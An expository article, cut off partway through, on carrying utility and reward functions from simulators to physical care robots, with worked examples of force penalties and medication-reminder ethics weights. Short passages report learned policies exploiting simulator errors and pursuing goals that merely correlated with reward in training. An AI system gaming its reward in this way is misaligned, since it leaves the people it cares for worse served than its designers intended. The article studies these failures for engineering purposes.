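# Transferring Utility Functions from Simulators to Physical Care Robots

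## What is transferred when a utility function leaves the simulator

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A robot can use one to choose between actions. Its software estimates the outcome of each action, scores those outcomes and picks the action with the highest score. Care robots wash people, steady them while they stand and remind them to take medicines, and they sometimes have to weigh the wishes of the person they assist (the care recipient) against that person's health. Engineers usually write and adjust the function in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings would move and react. There, the robot can repeatedly press too hard on a simulated arm without hurting anyone.

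Roboticists call the move from a simulator to a physical machine "sim-to-real transfer". They use the phrase whether they carry over the utility function itself, the particular numbers inside it, or only the behaviour they trained with it. Each of the three transfers can fail separately, and for different reasons.

### The parts of a utility function

The idea comes from decision theory. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lays out, each outcome o gets a real number U(o), and the expected utility of an act A is the average of those numbers, weighted by P_A(o), the probability of each outcome if one performs A:

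EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) U(o)

In the entry's example, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet scores 0, staying dry but encumbered 5, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella scores 5 on average and leaving it scores 4. If the three scores are changed to 2, 4 and 8, which keeps them in the same order, taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The spacing of the scores therefore matters as well as their order, at least when outcomes are uncertain. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no choice. An engineer can double a whole function without effect, but doubling only one part of it can change which choice scores highest.

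In robotics the function is very often a weighted sum:

U = Σ wᵢ fᵢ

Each term fᵢ is a quantity such as contact force or progress on the task. Its weight wᵢ sets how much it counts relative to the others and is negative for harmful quantities. Σ adds up the products wᵢfᵢ over all the terms. Listing the terms is often easier than choosing their weights. In tasks such as driving, it can be difficult to write down how to trade one aim against another, so Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed a sum of this kind over known features and tried to recover it from an expert's demonstrations.

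*Ground Reaction Force-Aware Model Predictive Control for Underactuated Upright Physical Assistance* (Biskup, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example for a machine that supports a standing person through cables attached to a belt. Its utility function is written as a cost, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. The cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations from a reference position and motion, plus the squared tension in each cable. The weights are 500 for horizontal position, 100 for vertical position, 50 for velocity, 1 for orientation and 0.001 for cable tension. With positions in metres and tensions in newtons, a horizontal error of 10 cm adds 500 × 0.1² = 5 to the cost at each predicted step, about the same as 71 N of tension in one cable. The raw weights, which differ by up to a factor of half a million, mean little without their units.

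The same controller also has hard limits, which the robot may not cross even to improve tracking or any other term in the utility function. The tension in each cable must stay between 10 N, so that the cable never goes slack, and 200 N. Biskup and colleagues chose their solver partly because some faster methods treat such limits as penalties, adding them as terms in the sum, and cannot guarantee that the robot stays within them.

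### Planners, policies and the reality gap

The cable robot uses a planner, which is software that scores possible actions with the utility function while the robot is running. A hundred times a second, the planner computes the best-scoring sequence of cable tensions for the next half second and applies the first step. Changing a weight in the utility function can therefore change the robot's next action. Biskup and colleagues tuned their weights through a live graphical interface.

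A policy is a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, engineers adjust the policy so that it collects as much reward as possible. The reward function is a utility function in step-by-step form, with a score at each moment instead of one for the final outcome. The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return, given here in a slightly simplified form of the definition in Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*:

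J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, t counts time steps from zero, sₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, aₜ is the policy's action at that step, and R is the reward function. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. E stands for the average over many runs, because events can differ between runs of the same policy.

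After training, the robot runs the policy, usually a neural network, and no longer computes the reward function R. Deleting the reward code from the robot would not change its behaviour, and engineers who want to change a weight in the reward function have to train again. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes both this arrangement and one in which the robot's controller keeps using the reward, among systems where a language model writes the reward. In Language to Rewards, a controller optimises the written reward in real time, so the user sees the effect at once. Eureka first has to train a policy in simulation for each candidate reward, with 16 candidates in every round.

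A simulator only approximates the physical world, and the reality gap is the set of differences between them that change what happens when the robot acts. Of the sources listed in the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues, contact and people matter most for care. Real materials deform, stick and slip, while simulators tend to use point contacts or simple springs to save computation. Simulated humans usually follow predefined motions with a few basic reactions. The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return on the robot. A policy can earn a high return in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, which makes its performance gap large.

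### Form, weights and policy

Transferring the form of a utility function means keeping its terms and the way they combine. This assumes that the same quantities still matter on the robot and that the robot can measure them. The second assumption may fail because a simulator can report the force on every patch of simulated skin, while a physical arm is limited to what its sensors can detect.

Transferring the weights also assumes that the rates of exchange still hold. A weight may also compensate for an error in the model. Biskup and colleagues set the orientation weight low, at 1, because their planner models the human body as a rigid cylinder and predicts its rotation poorly. The weight therefore reflects a defect of the model as well as a judgement about what matters. An engineer who copied it into a system with a better body model would be correcting for an error that was no longer there.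 The same weights served all six participants in their trials, which is encouraging, but the six were healthy adults with an average age of about 27.

A trained policy carries over the function and the simulator's physics together, with no easy way to separate them afterwards.

A small invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a robot has to move a person's arm, and its utility function is

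U = progress − 0.2 × peak force in newtons

so that 5 N of extra force cancels one point of progress. It can move slowly or fast. The slow action behaves the same in both worlds. The fast one meets far more resistance on the physical robot than in the simulator.

| Action | Progress | Force in simulation | Score in simulation | Force on the robot | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 10 N | 4 | 10 N | 4 |
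| Fast | 10 | 20 N | 6 | 45 N | 1 |

The function ranks the actions correctly in both worlds without any change to its terms or the 0.2. Fast is better at 20 N, and slow is better at 45 N. But a policy trained in the simulator has learned to go fast and still does so on the robot, where it scores 1 when it could have scored 4. Its performance gap is 5. A policy that always went slowly would have a performance gap of zero between the same two worlds.

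An error in the simulator does this damage only if it is large enough to reverse a choice. Fast ranks higher until its force passes 30 N, so a simulator that was wrong by 9 N would still have produced the right policy.

A planner only partly avoids the problem, because it must predict the force before it can score an action. If the prediction comes from the same faulty simulator, the planner will also compute 6 for the fast action and choose it. But measurements can correct the planner. Once the robot has recorded 45 N and updated its prediction, the unchanged utility function gives the fast action 1, and the planner switches to slow. Measurements don't correct the policy unless somebody retrains it.

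Changing the weight corrects the choice between slow and fast but introduces another error. At 0.5 per newton, the simulated scores become 1 for slow and 0 for fast, so training would produce the slow policy. Suppose there is also a medium action, with progress 8 and a force of 15 N both in the simulator and on the robot. Under the original weight, it scores 5 on the robot and is the best of the three. Under the altered weight, it scores 0.5 and loses to slow. The weight is meant to express how much force matters to a person, but the engineer has used it to compensate for a physics error, which makes the robot too timid wherever the simulated physics was already right.

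Hard limits need the same care. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 35 N as the safety limit for the forearm in a simulated bathing task. The fast action would pass this limit in simulation, where its force is 20 N, but exceed it on the robot. The number itself transfers, but it protects people only if the robot applies it to the force it measures.

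### Does the function transfer better than the policy?

Reward functions have traditionally been considered transferable. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) shows formally that a guarantee that a policy is close to the best possible under one set of dynamics need not hold under another, even with an identical reward. In practice, the guarantee holds when the dynamics are very similar in the states that matter, which is not the case for the slow and fast actions. Engineers can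 still use the reward to train a new policy under the new dynamics, as *DrS* (2024) points out.

This argument is sound for a reward function that is right to begin with, but weaker for one that software has inferred from people's behaviour. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour under one set of dynamics but favour different behaviour under another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of methods, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may not have the same best policies as the true reward under another, even when the two sets of dynamics are close. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), if the reward inside a planner is systematically biased, a more accurate model of the world can lead the planner to pursue the wrong goal more competently.

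A policy may also learn to pursue something that merely correlated with reward during training, a weakness the arm example leaves out. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this failure as occurring when a policy remains capable in a new setting but earns little reward there, because it appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one. If moving fast always earned reward in the simulator, the policy may have learned only to go fast, even if the training rewards were correct.

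The function and the policy are less separate than the arm example suggests. Li and colleagues compared two rewards for a four-legged robot, training both policies without varying the simulator's physics. The policy trained with a reward that Eureka found in simulation alone did not walk at all on the physical robot. Eureka's successor, DrEureka, adds a safety instruction for the language model that writes the reward, and the policy trained with its reward walked at 1.21 m/s. The choice of function can therefore affect how heavily a policy relies on movements that work only in simulation, apparently because a policy can earn a high simulated score by overdriving the motors.

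### Functions for decisions and functions for motion

All the examples so far concern aspects of motion such as force, speed and posture. A care robot also has to make other kinds of decisions, such as whether to remind someone who has missed a dose of medicine, report the missed dose to a nurse, or wait. The terms of a utility function for that choice might be the risk to health, the annoyance of another reminder and the loss of privacy when a nurse is told, none of which a sensor can measure directly.

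The two kinds of function also depend on different parts of the simulator. A motion function goes wrong on transfer mainly when the simulator models contact incorrectly. A decision function depends on how people respond, so if the simulated person always takes the pill after the second reminder, reminding will look better than it is. Because those responses are uncertain, the spacing of the scores matters here, as it did with the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if utility measures a person's preferences, there is no clear way to equate one person's 10 with another's. It is therefore doubtful that weights fitted to one care recipient suit the next.

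A robot may well need both a decision function for choosing whether to help someone stand now and a motion function for controlling how hard to pull. SayCan, an earlier system that Li and colleagues describe, works at the level of decisions. It scores descriptions of the robot's skills and weights each score by a learned estimate of whether the skill can succeed from the current state. It then runs the skill with the highest weighted score, though neither the score nor the estimate measures whether the person wants the help.

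### Where explicit functions remain in use

Many robots now learn without any written utility function. A vision-language-action model is a neural policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions, and developers typically train it first by imitation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the usual objective as minimizing the difference between the model's predicted actions and an expert's. The data reflect whatever trade-offs the expert made between speed and gentleness, but nobody has stated them.

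A robot trained only by imitation is limited by the quality of its demonstrations, as *FORCE* (2026) explains. Reinforcement learning, which brings rewards back into training, offers a way past that limit, and *ExToken* (2026) describes it as a recently adopted step after the initial training. The reward can come from a reward model, a learned system that estimates from sensor data how well a robot is doing, instead of a hand-written formula. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods built around these models, which are used to train policies, select data, monitor robots and choose between candidate actions.

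The second place a transferred utility function can be used is in a planner. Besides the cable robot, one example is the arm-rehabilitation controller in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (2026). Its cost function balances accurate tracking against the amount of assistance and the smoothness of its changes, under explicit limits on joints and torques. A planner can also use a learned score. In one experiment in *DenseReward* (2026), a reward model rates 28 candidate actions at every step. As Liang and colleagues point out, a planner that picks one action from a list only needs the candidates in the right order, whereas training exposes the reward to a policy that optimises against it.

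Explicit scores can also measure the performance of robots that never used them. In the bathing benchmark of He and colleagues, the tested systems receive only camera-based data and the robot's own position, while a separate scorer records peak force, the steadiness of that force and how close the person's joints come to their limits. The scorer reports these measures separately, so it needs no weights. The most successful system, a scripted controller in which a language model selects the movements, completed 72.9% of 140 simulated trials. When success also required contact with the correct body region and a peak force within the safety limit, the rate fell to 56.4%.

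## Writing a utility function for care decisions

Unlike the scorer in the bathing benchmark, a robot that finds a pill still in its tray has to weigh one value against another. Telling a nurse protects the person's health but goes against their wish to be left alone. If the robot uses a utility function to choose, someone has to decide how much utility to assign to being left alone.

Researchers have compiled lists of the values that might need a numerical weight. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed discussions of robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and two focus groups of technology ethicists then validated a list of topics and values. The list doesn't settle how much each value should count. Written examples of such weightings come from research rather than commercial products. *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022)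 found no evidence of ethical reasoning in the robots then on sale. Newer companion robots such as ElliQ use large language models to talk with people (Berlinger et al., 2026, *Building a Companion*), so any trade-offs they make may be embedded in a trained model and not written down.

### Utilibot: well-being as vital signs

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposed a household robot that would choose its actions by their expected effect on human well-being. The name comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. The paper is a design sketch, and Cloos did not build the robot.

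The first version would look after one person in a laboratory home full of sensors. It would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen countertop. In a medical emergency it would call an ambulance, give aspirin and oxygen, and transmit the person's vital signs from a wearable monitor. Two probabilistic networks would estimate the person's health and the hazards in the home, such as the chance of a fall on a wet floor. A third would add the robot's possible actions and the utility of the states they lead to, and a planner would work out the best action for every state the robot might enter. The robot would mop when the person was least likely to walk through the kitchen, because a wet floor makes a fall more likely and a fall lowers utility.

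Utility runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. In Cloos's example, a body temperature of 108°F (about 42°C) or more scores −1000, and a high fever of 104°F (40°C) might score −800. Cloos argues the scale is not arbitrary, because each species has known healthy values, such as a blood pressure of 120/80 in humans.

That argument fixes the ends of the scale but not the spacing between them. Suppose a person will certainly stay at 104°F unless the robot gives a treatment that either restores perfect vital signs or kills, with probability p of killing. The two options score the same when

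−1000p + 1000(1 − p) = −800

which gives p = 0.9. A robot that took these numbers at face value would recommend the treatment even if it killed 89 patients in 100. The −800 looks sensible at first, since a high fever is very bad but not quite as bad as death. But a person who would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to be rid of the fever needs it to score +998.

Critics of utilitarian machines objected that no computer could add up all the consequences of an action for everyone it affects. Cloos replies that most utilitarians judge whether an action is right by total well-being, but do not require anyone to calculate it before acting. The robot could therefore use ordinary decision theory to estimate the likely outcomes. This answers the objection about computation but does not determine how far apart the scores should be.

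The first Utilibot also has no term for what the person wants. If someone refused the aspirin, the robot would consider the refusal only through its effect on vital signs. Later versions would broaden well-being to cover pleasure and pain, with the help of a health questionnaire. Versions after that would cover something close to happiness and include a second person in the calculation. Even in those versions, Cloos does not score a person's right to refuse separately.

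### A simulated medication reminder

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, gave autonomy its own number. In their simulation, a robot reminds a resident of an assisted-living home to take a medicine. The resident snoozes the reminder, acknowledges it when it returns, and then does not take the medicine. The robot notices this and can alert a care worker, record the missed dose and reset its timer, or remind the resident again. Repeating the reminder forever has the same result as only recording the missed dose, since the resident still does not take the medicine.

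The robot must obey the resident's instructions, and it must report to the care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. A software layer called an ethical governor checks each possible action against these two rules, against scores for autonomy and well-being, and against an expert's opinions on similar cases.

The autonomy scores are short enough to give in full.

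| What the robot does | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Obeys the resident's instruction | 1 |
| Only records the missed dose | 0.5 |
| Acts when the resident has given no instruction | 0 |
| Follows up, with f counting the follow-ups | −0.1f |
| Disobeys an instruction, or reports to the care worker | −0.7 |
| Physically restrains the resident | −1 |

The 0.5 for recording assumes that the resident means to miss the dose. If the resident has simply forgotten, there is no decision to respect by staying silent. The penalty for following up grows linearly, so a seventh follow-up is penalized as much as reporting and a tenth as much as physical restraint, though few people would consider a tenth reminder as bad as being held down. This problem doesn't appear in the paper's runs because the longest includes only three follow-ups.

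Well-being depends on ε, the impact of the medicine (1 for a painkiller, 2 for blood pressure tablets, 3 for insulin), and on d, the number of doses missed in a row. Ramanayake and Nallur describe the possible effects with a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which they shift so that it starts at −1. Its shape and scale are

α = 1.325ε² − 9.475ε + 18.15

β = e^(−2.65 − d/2) + 0.01

and the program takes the most probable value as the well-being score. For α above 1, that value is −1 + (α − 1)β, which the program rounds to steps of 0.05. The three kinds of medicine give α = 10, 4.5 and 1.65. Recording counts the present dose as missed, so with no earlier misses it scores about −0.52 for a painkiller, −0.82 for blood pressure tablets and −0.97 for insulin. Reporting gets the same number with the sign reversed. The formula therefore assumes that telling the care worker does exactly as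 much good as a missed dose does harm, whatever the care worker then does.

The expert was an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years of experience in care facilities. For each stored case, the practitioner judged whether an action was acceptable and identified the value behind that judgement. In a new situation, the robot finds the three most similar stored cases and takes a vote among them, with closer cases counting for more.

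Each robot also has a "character", which consists of a setting C for autonomy, another for well-being, and a third for willingness to take risks. In the authors' earlier work the value settings ran from 1 to 10. The governor combines rules, expert and character as follows:

- If the expert approves of an action that breaks no rule, the governor accepts it.
- If the expert disapproves of an action that breaks a rule, the governor rejects it.
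- If the expert approves of an action that breaks a rule, the value behind the expert's opinion must score at least (10 − C)/10 and the other value at least (C − 10)/10, each with its own C. The risk must also stay within a limit that depends on the risk setting.
- If the expert disapproves of an action that breaks no rule, the governor rejects it when the value behind the opinion scores below (C − 10)/10, or when the risk exceeds the limit.

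Ramanayake and Nallur ran four characters through six cases. One favours autonomy and avoids risk ("cautious" in the table below), and another favours autonomy and accepts risk ("bold"). A third is balanced but leans slightly towards autonomy, and the fourth favours well-being and accepts risk. The simulated resident behaves the same way every time. The robot first finds the medicine untaken at step 10.

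| Medicine impact, doses already missed | Expert's advice | Autonomy, cautious | Autonomy, bold | Balanced | Well-being, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low, 0 | Record at step 19 | Keeps following up | Records after 2 follow-ups | Records after 2 follow-ups | Alerts after 1 follow-up |
| 2. Medium, 0 | Alert at step 19 | Alerts after 2 follow-ups | Alerts after 2 follow-ups | Alerts after 2 follow-ups | Alerts at once |
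| 3. High, 0 | Alert at step 10 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |
| 4. Low, 2 | Record at step 18 | Keeps following up | Records after 1 follow-up | Keeps following up | Alerts at once |
| 5. Medium, 2 | Alert at step 10 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |
| 6. High, 2 | Alert at step 10 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

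Character makes no difference in half of the cases, because the expert would follow the reporting rule. It matters most for the low-impact medicine, where the expert would break the rule and only record.

Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings average 4.1, and 47 of them lie between 3 and 5. The exception is a 2 for the balanced robot in case 4, where it kept asking the resident to take a low-impact medicine. The cautious robot did the same thing in that case and received a 3 from both ethicists. The difference makes some sense because the ethicists were supposed to consider each robot's character as well as its rules and the expert's opinion, so their ratings partly measure whether a robot acted in character. In case 5, the second ethicist expected both autonomy-favouring robots to put autonomy first even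 against the expert, and gave them only a 3 each.

The scores themselves have little support. One practitioner supplied the opinions, two ethicists judged the results, and no resident took part. The simulated resident never takes the medicine, so the simulation cannot show whether a third reminder works better than a second, or whether people start hiding pills after being reported by the robot. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that they deliberately simplified the dilemma and its surroundings, that the system is "not intended for real-world use", and that real use would require accurate utility models.

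### How much depends on the −0.7

Case 4 shows what a single assumed score can do. Alerting the care worker breaks no rule, but the expert would rather record the missed dose. If the expert's reason is autonomy, the governor rejects the alert when

−0.7 < (C − 10)/10

which means when the autonomy setting C is above 3. At exactly 3 the two sides are equal and the alert survives the test.

The −0.7 is the designers' judgment that reporting someone is as bad as disobeying them, not a measurement. If they had considered reporting a milder intrusion and scored it −0.4, the switch would have come at C = 6. In general, the switch comes at C = 10 + 10U, where U is the autonomy score for reporting, so each change of 0.1 in U moves it by one point on the ten-point setting. If a care home set its robot to 5, expecting a moderate respect for autonomy, the robot would reject or allow the alert depending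 on which of these two scores the designers had chosen.

The calculation agrees with the algorithm printed in the paper, provided that the result of the risk check and the expert's opinion stay the same. The algorithm applies the risk limit after the autonomy test, and this limit can reject the alert at any autonomy setting. The expert's opinion could also change, because the utility scores are among the features the program uses to find similar cases. Changing −0.7 to −0.4 might therefore bring up different cases with a different verdict.

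The same arithmetic helps to explain the lowest rating. To accept recording, which breaks a rule, the balanced robot needs an autonomy setting of at least 5, because recording scores 0.5. It also needs a well-being setting low enough for it to accept the missed dose. Recording scores about −0.52 for well-being in case 1 and −0.77 in case 4, so a robot with a well-being setting of 3 or 4 would record in case 1 and refuse to in case 4, as the balanced robot did. In case 4 it also rejected the alert as too great a loss of autonomy, so it could only follow up repeatedly. With a score of −0.4 for reporting and an autonomy setting of 5 or 6, calling the care worker would have passed the autonomy test.

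If the robot added the two values, its choice would still depend on the scores assigned. Ramanayake and Nallur do not add them in the medication simulation, but this can be done with their numbers. With equal weights, alerting scores −0.7 + w and recording scores 0.5 − w, where w is the size of the well-being effect, so alerting wins once w exceeds 0.6. The robot would then record in case 1 and alert in the other five, differing from the expert's final choice only in case 4. If alerting scored −0.4 instead of −0.7, the threshold would fall to w = 0.45, and the robot would alert the care worker over a single missed painkiller.

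The expert's cases limit the damage a wrong −0.7 can do. For insulin, the expert and the rule both favour an alert, so the governor accepts it without using the autonomy score. The harm comes in decisions where the rule and the expert differ, which are the ones the designers wanted a utility function to handle.

### Deriving a principle from judged cases

In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) derived a principle for balancing the features that matter in a dilemma when they conflict, instead of setting weights by hand. They used cases in which ethicists agreed on both those features and the right action. They expect such agreement to be common, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another.

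The same team's slides, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give a worked example of the method. The robot first establishes a set of facts, such as whether its battery is low, whether a reminder is due and whether the patient has refused medication. It then uses them to fill in a table of six actions and seven duties, where a positive number means the action satisfies the duty and a negative number means it violates it. Three duties (preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility) score 0 for every action. The other four are below, with a plain sum added for comparison.

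| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Under the principle, the robot gives the reminder. A plain sum of the duty values would not settle the choice, because charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1. The robot instead uses the principle to compare actions two at a time. It checks whether the differences between them on each duty meet any of several sets of minimum values, which software has inferred from the ethicists' verdicts. It then ranks its actions by these comparisons and carries out the top one.

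Anderson and colleagues ran the principle on a simulated robot and on a real one, a Nao. The Nao is a small humanoid that, according to AZoRobotics, walks on tabletops and can grasp objects such as pill bottles. A simulator can supply the fact that the patient has refused a pill, but a Nao has to infer it from sensor readings and human input, fill in its table, and then carry out the chosen action with its own motors and speech.

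Running the principle on a Nao is good evidence that this kind of decision software can run on a physical machine, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the duty values are right. Notifying an overseer reduces autonomy by 2 points and warning the patient reduces it by 1, on the physical robot as in the simulation. Finding out whether those numbers suit a particular resident, or whether residents take more of their medicine and still feel respected, would require studying residents. The Nao also faces few of the contact problems of a robot that lifts or washes people, since its care actions are mostly reminding, warning and notifying.

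The Agent-Deed-Consequence model instead assesses the character of whoever acts, the action itself and the results, as *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* explains. A judgement is positive if all three parts are positive, and negative if any part is negative. The paper proposes that a human should moderate the weights of the three parts, and Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* suggests the model as a transparent guide for care robots. In the medication dilemma, however, the basic rule makes both options negative. Reporting goes against the resident's wishes, so the deed is negative, and recording leaves the dose untaken, so the consequence is negative. The choice then depends on the weights.

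### Can autonomy and health share a scale?

A weighted sum implies that for every loss of autonomy, some gain in health exactly makes up for it. Many people doubt this. Suppose a resident is choosing between having the nurse told about a missed dose and keeping it private, and finds neither option better. The resident may remain just as torn after learning that the nurse would come five minutes sooner, which slightly improves the first option. No pair of numbers can represent these preferences, because unequal numbers would make one option better from the start, and if the numbers were equal, the slight improvement would break the tie.

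Ramanayake and Nallur share some of this doubt in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*. They write that care "does not admit neat ethical theorisation" and note that critics have found utilitarian, Kantian and rights-based ethics inadequate in real care settings.

Those who defend putting numbers on values point out that a robot has to act anyway. Cloos concludes that a robot's ethical considerations must be quantifiable, citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks's admission that robots lack the perception needed to apply abstract concepts such as harm. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* argues that the rivals of preference utilitarianism, which counts how far people get what they want, are probably very hard to formalise and much more likely to have consequences that seem plainly bad. These are good reasons for a programmer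 to want a common scale, but they do not show that the values share one.

The other replies are meant to work without an exchange rate. In an earlier simulation, Ramanayake and Nallur compare three approaches to a single dilemma. A robot follows a resident around the home to record daily activities, and the resident orders it to stay out of the bathroom. A visit normally lasts ten minutes, with a standard deviation of five, but in one run the resident never comes out. A robot that only follows rules waits outside indefinitely. A robot that adds up its scores for autonomy, well-being and battery charge goes in at step 271. A robot that combines rules, thresholds and expert cases, as in the medication study, goes in at step 43, which is 114 minutes earlier at 30 seconds per step.

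The assumed scores explain most of the delay, so the experiment is better evidence against those scores than against adding scores together. The robot earns 1 for autonomy if it obeys and stays out, and −0.7 if it disobeys and goes in. If going in counts as going to where the robot last saw the resident, it also earns a fixed 0.7 for well-being, for a total of 0. Staying out earns 1 plus a well-being score that slowly falls towards −1, and the battery counts equally for both options. Staying out therefore scores higher until well-being has fallen almost to −1. If obeying had earned 0.5 instead, the same robot would have gone in about 24 minutes after losing sight of the resident.

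The combined robot fails in another run, where the resident is well but takes 20 minutes. It still walks in at step 43. The other two robots respect the order and lose nothing by doing so.

Ordered rules avoid the need for an exchange rate between values most completely, because a higher rule always wins. They suit matters on which designers want no trade-off, such as the limits on force in the previous section. They work poorly for softer values, because even a trivial breach of a higher rule outweighs any harm under a lower one. A robot that ranks privacy first would wait outside the bathroom however badly the person inside needed help. Cloos makes a related complaint about Care-O-bot, a home-assistance robot whose designers relied on duplicate sensors, risk assessment and restrictions on movement. He calls this "hard coding" safety and doubts that it can last as robots become more autonomous.

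Thresholds test each value separately, so a large gain in health cannot offset an unlimited loss of autonomy. Each threshold still needs a number, and the robot's decision can depend heavily on it, as the −0.7 shows. Thresholds can also reject every good option, which is why the balanced robot followed up over a low-impact medicine.

Judging by past cases still depends on numbers, even though the practitioner only has to say whether an action is acceptable and why. The robot must decide which past cases resemble the present one, and in Ramanayake and Nallur's system it does this by measuring the distance between lists of features, which include the autonomy and well-being scores. Somebody has to choose how much a difference in autonomy adds to that distance compared with an extra missed dose, which again sets an exchange rate between the two, though a less visible one. Case-based judgement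 does have a practical advantage, because the program logs which cases influenced a decision. A nurse who thinks the robot was wrong to report someone can find the past verdict behind that decision and dispute it, which is harder to do with a weight of 0.3.

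## Writing and tuning a utility function for physical contact in simulation

An engineer has more measurements to use when writing a utility function for washing a resident's arm than for reporting to the nurse. A simulator can supply the force, speed and position of the washcloth at every step, but no sensor measures how much a resident minds a report. Two open-source simulators, Assistive Gym and Assistax, include reward functions built from such physical quantities. The terms and weights show what their designers assumed a person would want.

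### Assistive Gym: seven penalties

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) includes six simulated tasks: scratching an itch, bathing someone in bed, feeding, giving a drink, dressing, and lifting an arm back onto the bed. The reward at each time step is the sum of a task term and a preference term.

The task part of the utility function depends on the task. For scratching an itch, it rewards the robot for bringing the tool close to the target, pressing there with less than 10 N, and making small scratching motions. For bathing, it rewards wiping off markers spaced 3 cm apart along the arm. For feeding, it rewards moving the spoon towards the mouth and getting food into the mouth. For dressing, it rewards pulling the sleeve over the hand and up towards the shoulder.

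The preference part has the same form everywhere:

r_H = −Σ αᵢ ωᵢ Cᵢ

Each Cᵢ is a cost, ωᵢ is its weight, and αᵢ is 1 if the cost applies to the task and 0 otherwise.

| Cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hands | 0.25 |
| Force on the person away from the target | 0.01 |
| High force near the target (above 10 N) | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1 |
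| Force of a garment on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

Erickson and colleagues state these weights without deriving them or citing measurements of what people prefer. They give a formula only for the first cost and define the other six in their source code. If the second cost is in newtons and the fourth counts pieces of food, the function penalizes one spilled piece as heavily as 100 N on the wrong part of the body for a tenth of a second. The paper doesn't argue for this trade-off, though some people might accept it.

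The speed formula adds the speeds of the left and right hands, and for a one-armed robot it counts the single hand twice. A hand moving at 0.4 m/s therefore incurs a penalty of 0.2 per step on a one-armed robot, but 0.1 on a two-armed robot that keeps its other hand still. An engineer who moves the function from a two-armed robot to a one-armed robot doubles the weight on that hand's speed without changing the formula.

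Erickson and colleagues limited the strength of the simulated motors to make it less likely that a policy would learn to apply high forces. This safeguard is not part of the reward function, so someone who copies only the function will not have it.

Each of four commercial robots learned a separate policy for each task. Each training run lasted 10 million time steps, or about eleven and a half days of simulated time. With a simulated person who tried to hold still, the best robot succeeded in 88% of feeding trials, 54% of scratching trials, 24% of bathing trials and 8% of arm-lifting trials. In arm lifting, the robots often used the thin edge of the tool, which put high pressure on the arm. The reward function's pressure term penalized this heavily, but training still did not produce a good way to lift the arm.

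When the simulated person could move and learned alongside the robot, success rose by an average of 30.4 percentage points across the other five tasks. The success rate for bathing rose from 24% to 81%. However, the simulated person and the robot shared one reward, so training pushed the person towards movements that helped the robot score. A care recipient who is tired, frightened or in pain may not move that way.

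### Assistax: a bonus for the right force

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) implements five similar tasks on graphics processors. A typical training run takes about 20 minutes, compared with roughly 8.3 hours for the equivalent run in Assistive Gym, although the paper describes this comparison as indicative rather than controlled. An engineer can therefore try many more reward functions in a day. Assistax is faster partly because its physics is simpler. Every body is rigid, most shapes are capsules or boxes, and the simulator ignores collisions between parts that are unlikely to meet.

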